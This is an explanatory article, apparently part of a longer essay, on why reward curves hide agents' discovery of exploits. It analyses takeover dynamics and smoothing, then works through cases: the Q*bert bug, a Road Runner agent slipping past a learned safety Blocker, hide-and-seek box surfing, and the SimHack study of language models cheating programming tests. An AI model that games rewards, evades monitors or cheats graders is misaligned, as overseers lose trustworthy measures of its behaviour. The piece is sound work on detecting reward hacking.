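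Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer method common in training language models, falls between the two. It compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(x(1 − x)) when rewards are 0 or 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division lowers the power from 2 to 3/2.

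In the next table, the exploit starts at a share of 0.01 percent under each rule. All the rules have the same speed at a share of one half, which makes them comparable.

| Rule | Growth in proportion to | Updates from 0.01% to 1% | Updates from 0.01% to 50% | Updates from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by payoff | x(1 − x) | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Policy gradient divided by the spread | [x(1 − x)]^(3/2) | 130 | 144 | 8 |
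| Plain policy gradient | x²(1 − x)² | about 3,570 | about 3,610 | 10 |

The visible rise takes 6 to 10 updates in every row, but the flat stretch before it grows from a few updates to thousands. Under plain policy gradient, the agent performs the exploit about once per batch from the start, yet the median score stays flat for more than 3,600 updates. A long plateau therefore doesn't prove that the exploit hasn't occurred yet. Counting how often the agent performs the exploit would reveal it throughout the plateau.

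A larger reward can shorten the plateau. In plain policy gradient, the speed is proportional to D, so a huge reward partly makes up for an exploit's rarity. Dividing by the spread removes most of this effect.

### When the learner sees ranks or clipped rewards

Many evolutionary algorithms use only the order of the scores. In a binary tournament, which selects the better of two individuals, an exploit that scores a million has no more advantage over normal play than one that scores 8,001. Goldberg and Deb show that a rare winner's share of the population at most doubles per generation under this method, and that the same is true on average of linear ranking, which sorts the population and assigns copies by position. In a tournament of s individuals, a rare winner's share multiplies by up to s per generation. By their formula, the best of 10,000 individuals takes about 16 generations with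 tournaments of two to fill the population, and about 4 with tournaments of 16.

Compared with selection on raw scores, ranking slows the spread of an exploit with a very large score advantage but speeds the spread of one with a small advantage. Suppose the exploit scored 8,080 instead of 1,000,000, which is 1 percent more than the other agents. Selection on raw scores would need about 926 generations to bring it from one in 10,000 to half of the population. A binary tournament would still need about 13 if the scores contain no noise.

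*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses ranks for a related purpose. Its algorithm adds random noise to one set of parameters, tests many noisy copies and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well. It converts the scores to ranks before each update so that a single outlier doesn't dominate. In the example, a copy with a million points would influence the update only slightly more than the runner-up.

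Clipping does something similar to individual rewards. Agents trained on Atari games often have every reward clipped to the range from −1 to 1. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that this hides the size of large rewards from the agent, and *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that the agent then optimises how often it receives rewards instead of their sum. Suppose a normal episode earns its 8,000 points in 80 rewards of 100, while the exploit gives its million points in a single reward and then ends the episode. After clipping, normal play is worth 80 and the exploit is worth 1, so training would suppress the exploit. If the exploit instead gave 10,000 rewards of 100, clipping would leave its advantage intact.

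Reward clipping can make a score curve misleading, because researchers often plot the original game score while the agent learns from the clipped one. A spike to a million may be a lucky episode from which the agent learned nothing.

### Losing the first hit

The first agent to use an exploit can also disappear before passing it on. The population genetics paper *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* gives the chance that a new mutant leaves no copies in the next generation as about e^(−(1+s)), where 1 + s is the average number of copies it leaves. For a mutant with a slight advantage, this is about 37 percent.

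In the example the exploit doubles, so s is 1 and the chance of immediate loss is about 14 percent. Including losses in later generations, the total is about 20 percent. It would therefore take an average of 1.25 first hits for one to catch on, and the mean wait would rise from 100 to 125 updates.

Some selection rules are much worse than others at keeping a good individual. Rudolph's *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* analyses a rule that draws two individuals and overwrites a random member of the population with a copy of the better one. Under this rule, a single best individual dies out in almost half of all runs, even though it wins every comparison it enters. If the copy overwrites the worst member instead, the best individual can't die out.

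When an exploit appears in a population and is then lost, the best score rises briefly and falls back. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) plotted the best and average fitness of evolving bit strings and saw isolated spikes in the best fitness during long flat periods. Each spike was a fitter mutant that then died out, either by chance or because further mutations ruined its descendants. In a run like this, the exploit has already occurred several times before it takes over the population, which is the event people remember as its discovery.

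A policy-gradient agent can waste a hit in a different way, because one lucky episode among 10,000 may barely change the policy. If each hit only doubled the probability of the exploit, starting from one in a million, the average wait for the next hit would fall from 100 updates to 50, then to 25, and so on. Reaching about one hit per batch would take seven hits and almost 200 updates. The best score would spike at shrinking intervals, which researchers could use as a warning of the jump.

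### Exploits with several steps

An exploit that takes several steps is rare because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Four steps that each happen by chance once in 32 episodes occur together about once in a million, if they are independent. When only the complete sequence earns a reward, the agent has to wait the full 100 updates. When each step is rewarded, the agent finds a first step more than 300 times in the first batch, and the score rises in four smaller jumps. Even smaller steps produce a smooth curve, as one would expect for Sims's twitching swimmers.

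A population can reach a higher score through intermediate steps that don't change fitness. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield measured how long a population of 250 bit strings took to reach a target through such steps. It took about 25 generations on average when the target was two mutations away, and about 227 when it was four away. If the intermediate steps lower fitness, the wait can be orders of magnitude longer. It then depends mainly on the number of steps, and much less on how harmful they are.

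An agent may also learn some of the steps for unrelated reasons. If ordinary training turns three of the four steps into habits, the probability of the full exploit rises from one in a million to one in 32. The next batch then contains hundreds of successful exploits, and the score may rise sharply after a long plateau. The jump comes from the earlier learning, which someone could have measured if they had known what to look for.

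Learning can also move the agent further from the exploit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes an agent with three actions that starts out choosing the worst one 94 percent of the time. If it starts with a 5 percent chance of choosing the best action and a 1 percent chance of choosing the middling one, it is close to the best policy after 100 iterations. If those two probabilities are swapped, it first learns the middling action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move off it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action at a later stage keeps becoming less likely until the agent has learned the stages that action depends on.

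Schaul and colleagues found the same pattern when one neural network learns several tasks at once. Improving at one task makes the network worse at the others, so it learns them one after another, with a plateau before each. With eight tasks, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. An agent that is very good at ordinary play could similarly stay on a plateau for a long time before it learns an exploit, even one it already performs occasionally.

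### Averaging and smoothing

Averaging over seeds can remove the plateau. In the example, the exploit takes over each run about 13 updates after the first hit. Averaged over very many seeds, the share using the exploit is about 39 percent at update 63, 63 percent at update 113 and 95 percent at update 313. The averaged curve climbs fastest early and then levels off, as though the agent had been learning the exploit steadily from the start.

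The median over seeds instead jumps at about update 82, when the exploit has taken over in half the runs. The interquartile mean climbs between about update 42 and update 152. Before about update 42, it discards every run that has found the exploit. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns against this kind of trimming. In a simple grid task, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner for good, and dropping them as outliers would have hidden a real weakness of the algorithm, just as trimming hides early exploits here.

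In animal learning experiments, many animals go from novice to expert quickly, but the group's average learning curve hides these jumps. *Slow or sudden*, a review of this research, traces psychologists' complaints about averaged curves back to the 1930s, long before machine learning.

Language models behave similarly on some tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten random initializations at each of five model sizes and finds that certain abilities appear sharply during training, at times that depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that on tasks a model either masters or fails, the average over seeds improves gradually with model size, while the most common result jumps once successful runs outnumber failures. A comparison that uses one seed per size can therefore show a sudden jump when only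 the probability of success has changed.

Smoothing makes a jump within a single run look more gradual. A moving average over 100 updates spreads a 6-update rise over about 106 updates. If the average at each point includes the 50 updates on either side, the smoothed curve also starts to rise about 50 updates before the real one. This apparent early warning depends on data that wasn't available at the time. An average of only past updates avoids this but shows the jump late. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* dates the onset of exploits from smoothed signals and gives an interval as well as a single step, because the exploits it studies emerged gradually.

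### Where the simple model fails

The waiting formula treats episodes as independent draws with a fixed p. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield tested something close to this assumption by varying population size. Doubling the number of independent searchers should halve the wait, but in their simulations doubling the population cut it only by a factor of about 1.7. Members of an evolving population are related and so resemble each other, which means many of the extra ones repeat what others have tried. Doubling the mutation rate cut the wait by a factor of about 2.5, because it makes individuals move faster and also spreads them out.

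The value of p doesn't stay fixed during a plateau either. In Crutchfield and van Nimwegen's runs, average fitness hardly changed between jumps, but the strings kept changing in ways that didn't affect fitness, until one of them was a single mutation away from an improvement. The chance of a jump was higher at that moment than at the start of the plateau. A population or policy can therefore move closer to an exploit while its score stays flat, and the wait is memoryless only if the population or policy isn't changing.

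At the other extreme, p can be zero. Rad and colleagues note that an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the update can only amplify actions the agent sometimes takes. A softmax never assigns an action exactly zero probability, but one in 10^15 is effectively zero in a run of a few million episodes.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape (2026)* describes a plateau as a period the agent spends near one imperfect solution, and a jump as its move to another. This explanation does not require the agent to be waiting for a lucky episode. The theory predicts that a measure of the policy's complexity will rise during the move.

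The takeover formula has a fixed growth rate k, which does not fit the results of a set of experiments on language models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs in which models learned to solve programming problems and could also cheat the tests that graded them. They recorded the first step at which a model cheated in at least half of its sampled answers. If k were the same in every run, a model that cheated more often at the start would always reach that point sooner, but in one comparison the model with the higher initial rate took substantially longer.

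The starting model alone didn't determine when the takeover happened either. The timing also changed with the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems, and it varied between runs with the same settings. One plausible reason is that the advantage of cheating depends on how well the model can solve the problems honestly. A model that fails every problem gains the full reward by cheating, while one that has learned to solve most of them gains very little, so k shrinks as the model's honest performance improves.

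## What did the curves show when agents found bugs in video games?

In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg trained neural networks on eight Atari games, and one network found a bug in Q\*bert worth almost a million points, much like the invented example of a score that leaps from 8,000 points to a million. The researchers published their training curves, as few of the people behind the anecdotes did. But each point on the curves comes from only two test episodes, so the curves could have missed the exploit much of the time.

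### The Q\*bert bug

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and has to change the colour of every cube by landing on it, while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested whether a basic evolutionary method from the 1970s could match the more specialised one that Salimans and colleagues had applied to Atari games.

The method trains a network with about 1.7 million parameters, which looks at four recent frames of the game and takes the action with the highest output. Each round of training has four steps:

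1. The program makes 798 copies of the current network and adds different random noise to each.
2. Each copy plays one episode.
3. The program ranks the copies by score and selects the best 50.
4. It averages the noise of those 50, giving more weight to higher ranks, and adds the result to the current network.

The program then discards all the copies and starts the next round from the updated network.

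A run lasted ten hours on 400 processors. The researchers call this five hours, because 800 processors would have taken half as long. They did three runs per game and tested each network in 30 episodes at the one-hour mark and again at the end. The table gives the mean Q\*bert scores and their spread.

| Rank among the three runs | After one hour | After five hours |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
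| Second | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Third | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The researchers ranked the runs separately at each time, so a row in this table doesn't follow a single run. The run that ended with a score of 263,242 may have been first, second or third after one hour. At least one run got worse, since the lowest score after five hours is below all three scores after one hour.

The top score comes from the bug. The network completes the first level and then hops from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game doesn't advance to the second round, the cubes start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode times out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that it "certainly doesn't look right" (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). He didn't know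 the Atari version's code, but doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way.

The network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test episodes. Those eight episodes each scored just under a million, and the other 22 scored low. The average was about 263,000, with a spread larger than the average, and probably no episode scored close to the average.

The test episodes differed only in how long the agent did nothing at the start, a random delay of up to 30 steps. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) point out that Atari games are otherwise deterministic. The network's choices are deterministic too, so a given delay should always lead to the same game. The bug therefore seems to have worked after roughly a quarter of the possible delays.

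After one hour, each of the three networks got the same score in all 30 episodes, so none of them was using the bug. One run must have started using it in the remaining four hours, though the bug could have first occurred earlier in one of the discarded copies.

Three runs are too few to estimate how often this method finds the bug, because one success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 percent. The researchers also ran their own version of the method from Salimans and colleagues three times. The best of those runs averaged 12,775 points after five hours, so it had not learned to use the bug either.

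### How the curve could miss a million points

The published curves plot the results of tests that one processor ran on the current network twice per round during training. Chrabaszcz and colleagues filtered out noise for clarity. They report that both methods often plateaued for long periods, stuck in a solution that small changes did not improve.

Two episodes can easily miss a bug that needs the right starting delay. If the current network was as unreliable as the final one, the chance that both tests would miss the bug is (22/30)², or about 54 percent. The chance that exactly one would hit it is about 39 percent, and the chance that both would is about 7 percent. If each point is the average of its two tests, an unfiltered curve would jump between a few thousand points, half a million and nearly a million, even if the network had stopped changing.

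A moving average would turn the flicker into a plateau at about 250,000. A moving median over a long enough window would remove the exploit from the plot, because more than half of the points are low. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't specify which filter they used.

The curve would be even less sensitive while the exploit was still rare. In the averaging step, the copy with rank i gets a weight proportional to

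ln(50.5) − ln(i)

With 50 selected copies, the best one gets 8.2 percent of the weight, the second 6.8 percent and the last 0.02 percent. The best copy gets the same 8.2 percent whether it wins by ten points or by a million. With 1.7 million parameters, the random changes in different copies point in almost unrelated directions, so the current network moves only about 8 percent of the way towards the winner. The program then discards the winner. After one copy first hits the bug, copies in the next round could therefore be only slightly more likely to hit it.

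The next table applies the published weights to different stages of a takeover, assuming that the current network triggers the bug as often as its noisy copies do.

| Copies that hit the bug, out of 798 | Their share of the update | Plotted points with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 51% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 12% |
| 213 (the final network's rate) | 100% | 46% |

Once ten copies per round hit the bug, they supply half of the update, but only one in 40 plotted points includes a hit. When 50 copies hit it, they are the only ones selected for the update, yet seven in eight plotted points still include no hit. The exploit could therefore drive almost all of the training while the curve showed an ordinary plateau.

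The program ranked all 798 copies by score, so the run did produce the data needed to see this. A plot of the best score in each round would have shown the first hit immediately. Without those scores, nobody can tell how many rounds passed between the first hit and the takeover, or whether earlier hits died out.

### Baiting an enemy off the edge

The same method found a second way to collect points in Q\*bert. The agent scores a few points at the start, then stops trying to finish the level and lets an enemy follow it to the edge of the pyramid. When the enemy is right next to it, the agent jumps off and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so the agent can repeat the process.

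This exploit should produce a different curve. Each successful jump adds to the score, so a network that manages three cycles before something goes wrong outscores one that manages two, and selection can lengthen the loop step by step. The blinking cubes probably leave less room for gradual improvement, because a network that almost triggers the bug seems to earn only what it would have earned anyway. This comparison is partly a guess, since nobody knows what triggers the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also don't link the baiting strategy to any of the scores in their table.

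Their agents found a similar source of points in Alien, where they learned to pick up an item that makes them invincible and then wait where new enemies appear. They never learned to notice when the invincibility ran out, but even this flawed version earned points, which is typical of a graded exploit.

### StarCraft and NetHack: exploits that looked like learning

Both of the StarCraft exploits can produce the kind of gradual rise that Jakob Foerster's team took for normal progress.

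An agent rewarded for damage can earn more by letting enemy shields regrow before shooting again, and the extra reward grows with each repetition. Suppose destroying a unit earns 200 points, and each wait lets its shield recover by 10 points. An agent that waits once earns 210, and one that waits five times earns 250. Training can therefore extend the exploit gradually, without any lucky discovery.

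When agents leave the controlled area, the game's built-in AI takes over. Leaving might be all-or-nothing within a single battle, but the plotted reward averages many battles. If the agents leave in a tenth of their battles, then a fifth, then half, the average climbs as it would if they were slowly learning to fight. The curve should level off near the built-in AI's win rate. Comparing the agents' win rate with the built-in AI's would have been an easy check, although a team that had really learned to fight might have reached the same level by coincidence.

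The two accounts disagree about the order of the exploits, and neither includes a curve. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents began to leave the area after the designers had fixed the shield reward. But Foerster, in the same collection, writes that the agents left in "the first experiments" without the extra reward.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) includes a curve for the NetHack agents that hallucinated their way to the Oracle. These agents received two rewards. The game gave 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing otherwise. The second reward was based on choices by a language model, Llama 2, which compared pairs of NetHack's short on-screen messages and picked the one that suggested better play. A smaller network learned to turn these choices into a reward, which shrank each time a message repeated within an episode.

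The paper's plot of success rates on the Oracle task shows a best result of about 30 percent, though Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent. None of the comparison methods learned anything useful on this task. Klissarov and colleagues present the result as the first progress on it without human demonstrations. They also coin the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where combining a well-behaved reward with a task reward produces an agent that defeats the purpose of the task.

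The success rate counts finding either a real Oracle or a hallucinated one, so its rise doesn't show which one the agent found. Rewarding the agent for how deep it got in the dungeon would have avoided this problem, because the hallucinating agents never left the first level.

The agent gets no reward until it has eaten a yellow mold, the monster that causes hallucinations, and a nearby creature happens to look like the Oracle. But the longer it waits for that creature to change, the more likely it is to succeed. If the creature had a 1 in 400 chance of looking like the Oracle at each time step, an agent that survived for 100 steps would succeed 22 percent of the time, and one that survived for 400 steps would succeed 63 percent of the time. Once an agent can reach the hallucination, its success rate can therefore rise gradually as it learns to wait longer.

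The second reward may have taught the agent some of these steps, and perhaps much of the exploit, before the exploit earned any task reward. On NetHack's ordinary score task, agents trained only on the language model's preferences killed more monsters and survived longer than agents trained on the score. Both habits would help an agent kill a mold and then wait beside a monster. Because the second reward shrank when messages repeated, it also encouraged the agent to try unusual things, such as eating what it had killed.

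### Counting deaths in Road Runner

Road Runner has the most informative published plot of the games discussed so far, because the researchers measured the behaviour behind the exploit as well as the reward. The player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. Agents often learn to die on purpose at a precise moment in Level 1. They then have to repeat part of the level, which earns them more points than playing Level 2 would, because Level 2 takes them a long time to master.

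In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted to train an agent that never died on Level 1. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any move that would kill the bird. An image classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over.

At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, its death rate rose close to that of an agent without any supervision, which died about once every 200 frames. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the level, which is presumably why the Blocker failed there.

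Saunders and colleagues plot reward and death rate over the run and mark the point at which the agent learned the exploit. The death rate had already spiked a few times before then, but reward tended to fall as deaths rose, so the researchers interpret those spikes as ordinary failures of the Blocker.

Frequent deaths with a good reward mean that the agent gains reward by dying. Spotting this requires both curves, since the reward alone gave no reason to suspect the later deaths and the deaths alone would have raised several false alarms. The early spikes in deaths were still a warning, because they showed that the Blocker had gaps, one of which the agent later exploited.

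The 16 million frames measure how long the agent took to get past this Blocker. Agents without a Blocker were already known to die on purpose in Road Runner, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard the trick is to find in the ordinary game.

Afterwards the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from one death in 500 frames to one in 10,000.

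### A score that was too high for the software

In Montezuma's Revenge, a software bug penalized agents for playing too well. Before Ecoffet and colleagues published their work, the best published average under the usual test conditions was 11,618 points. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. When they gave it information about the game, such as which room the agent was in and which keys it held, its agents could score more than a million points.

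The game's score counter rolls over at one million. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software that connects agents to Atari games, recorded the sudden drop as a reward of −1 million. No earlier agent had scored high enough to reveal the problem.

This is the reverse of what happened with Feldt's aircraft brakes, where an overflow turned a terrible result into a perfect one. An agent trained with the Montezuma fault could learn to stop just short of a million points, and its curve would then flatten as though it had reached the limit of its ability. Ecoffet and colleagues show no curve from the faulty version, so we don't know whether an agent would have learned this. With the fault fixed, their agents averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human record of 1.2 million. Those games were limited to 400,000 frames each. Without that limit, one agent often scored more than 40 million.

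Other games may have similar score ceilings. Go-Explore's exploration phase reached 999,975 points in Q\*bert, 999,990 in Frostbite and 999,999 in Video Pinball. Counters that roll over at a million would explain why the scores in such different games are nearly identical, but Ecoffet and colleagues describe the fault only for Montezuma's Revenge.

A second bug in the same software kept an agent on its last life from moving on to the next level of Montezuma's Revenge. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, because dying carried no penalty. It often reached the treasure room at the end of the level on its last life and got stuck. This would also appear as a plateau on a curve, although the agent had already done everything needed to finish the level. The researchers avoided the problem by ending each episode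 at the first death.

### Mapping a hole in a wall

Researchers at the game company Electronic Arts used learning agents to search for bugs on purpose. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues built small test levels, one of which had a wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. Agents earned a reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away from it.

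The researchers' heat maps show where the agents spent their time after 5 million steps, after 30 million steps and at the end of training. Early on, the agents spread evenly across the level. By the end, they took a nearly optimal route to the goals, straight through the wall. A conventional scripted agent, which follows paths the developers computed in advance, never used the shortcut.

Agents probably walked through the wall long before this became their usual route. They earn a reward for each step straight toward a goal, and the wall doesn't block them, so even an untrained agent could pass through it by accident. This makes the exploit easy to find and lets agents learn it gradually.

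In the level with the missing wall, the agents reached half of the maximum reward after 70.8 million frames and 80 percent after 88.2 million, or about 25 percent more training. In two harder levels, which required jumping and climbing, reaching 80 percent took over 50 percent more training than reaching half. The reward therefore rose more steeply in the level with the missing wall, but the levels differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the shortcut.

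The maps are also hard to match to the rise in reward, because they give training time in steps while the reward figures give it in frames. The agents repeat each action three times, so a step may cover three frames. If it does, the second map shows the agents after 90 million frames, when they had already reached 80 percent of the maximum reward. If a step is one frame, the map shows them well before they reached half the maximum.

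A heat map of agents' positions can still reveal bugs that a reward curve cannot. Players shouldn't be able to stand inside a solid wall, so a single recorded position there would expose a bug, even if it barely changed the average reward. In another test level, Bergdahl and colleagues planted five spots where a player gets stuck, and they found all five by plotting where the agents were when their time ran out.

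## What did the curves show in the hide-and-seek experiment?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced the fullest published record of agents finding an exploit late in a long run. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2020) plots the agents' reward over 500 million episodes, along with eight measures of how they used objects. The experiment is best known for box surfing, in which agents ride across the arena on top of boxes. When surfing appeared, it raised one of the eight measures slightly.

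### The game and its reward

Two teams play in a square arena simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The walls and rooms change from game to game. Agents can push themselves in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

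A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns points, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. Nobody earns points for touching a box or a ramp.

The reward therefore depends on almost nothing except how long the hiders stay hidden. If all of them are out of sight for a fraction h of the scored steps, and nobody leaves the arena, the hiders' return is

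144 × (2h − 1)

and the seekers' return is the same number with the opposite sign. Hiders who are never seen score 144, and hiders who are visible half the time score 0.

The agents train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, by playing against copies of themselves. Each team's opponents improve along with it, so a flat reward can mean that neither team is learning or that both are learning equally fast.

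### Six strategies

| Strategy | Episodes played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| Hiders build forts | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach | about 110 million |
| Seekers surf on boxes | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | about 458 million |

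Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts surfing at almost 390 million games, slightly later than Baker and colleagues do.

Each new strategy countered the previous one. The hiders built forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to move a ramp up to the fort and jump in. After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and lock them there.

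Baker and colleagues had believed that this ramp defence would be the last strategy to emerge. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies had surprised them. The next one, surfing, took another 270 million episodes to appear. A default run needed about 34 hours to play 132 million episodes and reach ramp defence, so at the same speed surfing would have taken nearly three more days. If the researchers had stopped at 200 million episodes, they would have missed it.

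These dates presumably mark when each strategy became common enough to recognise. Neither account gives the date when surfing first occurred or when a researcher first saw it.

### How a seeker surfs

The seeker pushes an unlocked box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box, which is too tall to climb directly. It then grabs the box underneath it and pushes itself towards the hiders' shelter, and the box moves with it. From the top, the seeker can see over walls.

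A person standing on a crate can't do this. If they push the crate forward with their feet, the crate pushes them backward equally hard. The two forces cancel, so the person and the crate together don't move unless something outside pushes them.

In the simulation, the push does come from outside. The program adds a force F to the agent's body whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Suppose the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, the friction coefficient between box and floor is μ, and gravity is g. Once the agent has grabbed the box, the two can start to slide if F is greater than μ(m + M)g, and they accelerate at

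a = F/(m + M) − μg

This shortcut is harmless on the floor, where an agent pushed by an invisible force looks just like an agent running. It produces physically impossible motion only when the agent stands on an object it can also grab.

The long wait fits an exploit with several steps. Seekers already knew how to climb ramps, but climbing one locked at the edge of the arena gained them little, so training may have made them less likely to try. Bringing a box to the ramp was also useless unless the seeker then climbed the ramp. Once a seeker was on the box, even a short ride could reveal a hider behind a wall. Seekers therefore probably gained nothing until they jumped onto the box, and after that gained more as they surfed better. This is a guess, because Baker and colleagues did not publish how often seekers completed each step.

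### What happened to the reward

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes as a defence against surfing, though one would expect it to recover at that point. Baker and colleagues warn in a footnote that a team's reward doesn't necessarily change when agents discover a new skill.

The researchers think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box within 96 steps. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The hiders did have a defense against surfing, but anyone who watched only the reward would have concluded that they didn't.

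The reward would have been even less useful for spotting surfing early. Suppose hiders normally stay hidden for the whole game, but a surfing seeker sees them for half of the scored steps. Each game with surfing then changes both teams' returns by 144 points. If seekers surf in 1 percent of games, the average return changes by 1.44 points, which is half a percent of the height of a plot that runs from −144 to 144. No hide-and-seek exploit can earn a team more than 144 points per game, whereas the Q\*bert bug could multiply the score by a hundred.

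The reward plot shows the average of three runs with different seeds and a dotted line for each run, so readers can see whether the runs changed at different times.

### What happened to the boxes and ramps

The other plots cover the boxes and ramps. For each type of object, the researchers recorded the farthest that any one moved and how many the agents had locked. They did this for the whole game and for the preparation phase, which makes eight measures.

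Several strategies are easy to find in these plots. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. When hiders learned to defend against surfing, they locked more boxes during preparation. Surfing itself only slightly increased how far boxes moved in the main part of the game.

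The increase may have been so small because the measure was the largest movement of any box, and agents already moved boxes for other reasons. If some box moves 6 metres in an ordinary game, a seeker who surfs 5 metres on a different box doesn't change the measure. A seeker who surfs 8 metres raises it by 2 metres, but if that happens in one game out of ten, the average rises by only 20 centimetres.

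A better measure would have been the number of steps in which an agent holds a box while standing on it. The simulator tracks the position of every agent and box, so this would have been easy to count, but only once someone had thought of surfing.

### Ratings, custom statistics and transfer tests

In its post about the experiment, OpenAI explains why each of the usual ways to track progress can miss a new strategy. Reward is ambiguous because the opponents are learning too.

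Ratings such as Elo and TrueSkill estimate a player's strength from who beats whom. In Elo, a lead of 200 points means the stronger player should win about 76 percent of the time. Testing new seekers against older hiders could therefore show progress that the ordinary reward doesn't. But the rating would rise in the same way whether the seekers had learned to surf or just become better at chasing.

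Custom statistics, such as the movement of boxes, reveal more about behaviour but are still ambiguous. For example, the distance an object moved doesn't show where it went. Designing good statistics also gets harder and takes more work as environments grow.

Later research has mostly used such statistics to find strategies that were already known. *AutoDIME* (2022) detects ramp use from an increase in the average distance ramps move. In *SRL* (2023), Mei, Fu and colleagues track the number of ramps hiders lock during preparation. Both measures work well for their purpose, but neither would reveal that seekers had started to surf.

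As an alternative, OpenAI proposed separate tests for skills such as remembering hidden objects, navigating and building. On many of these tests, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or finished with better results than agents starting from scratch, but the differences were not drastic. The agents could build shelters during the game but couldn't readily use that skill in a new task with little extra training. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned each skill in a way that was too closely tied to the rest of the game.

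That makes a poor test result hard to interpret, since an agent may fail a building test yet build well in the game it knows. Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six phases, but comparing saved agents can only show that a new skill appeared somewhere between two of them. The tests targeted skills the researchers expected agents to acquire, and they hadn't expected surfing.

### Running away and pushing ramps through walls

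Surfing was one of several exploits. In early versions of the environment, the playing area had no boundary, so hiders could grab an object and run away forever while using it as a shield. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders therefore always won. According to Packt Hub's summary of the OpenAI announcement, hiders learned this only "in rare cases". Both can be true if hiders discovered the trick in few runs but always won once they had.

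The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for going outside an 18-metre square. Being hidden earns 1 point per step, so the penalty cancels the reward from ten hidden steps. Even if an agent found a way past the walls, the trick would lose it more points than it gained.

Hiders also found a way to remove ramps from the arena. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, an error in MuJoCo's handling of contact let the ramp pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. This resembles the soft robots that sank into the ground between time steps.

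A team that does this benefits as much as a team that locks its ramps, so the two would be hard to tell apart by reward. The object measures could separate them, because the ramps would move during preparation without more ramps being locked. Seekers also exploited contact, and could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

OpenAI showed these behaviours in short videos. The published accounts don't say when in training the behaviours appeared or how quickly they spread, so the behaviours are no better documented than the anecdotes from evolutionary runs.

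### Is surfing a bug?

Sources describe surfing in different ways. When OpenAI announced the results on Twitter, it wrote that the agents had learned to "break our simulated physics", according to The Sociable. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator. But in the explanation they quote, OpenAI attributes it to the way agents move, and Dharna and colleagues added the words "in MuJoCo" themselves. Quanta Magazine treats surfing as an innovative use of tools and notes that nothing in the program prohibited climbing on boxes.

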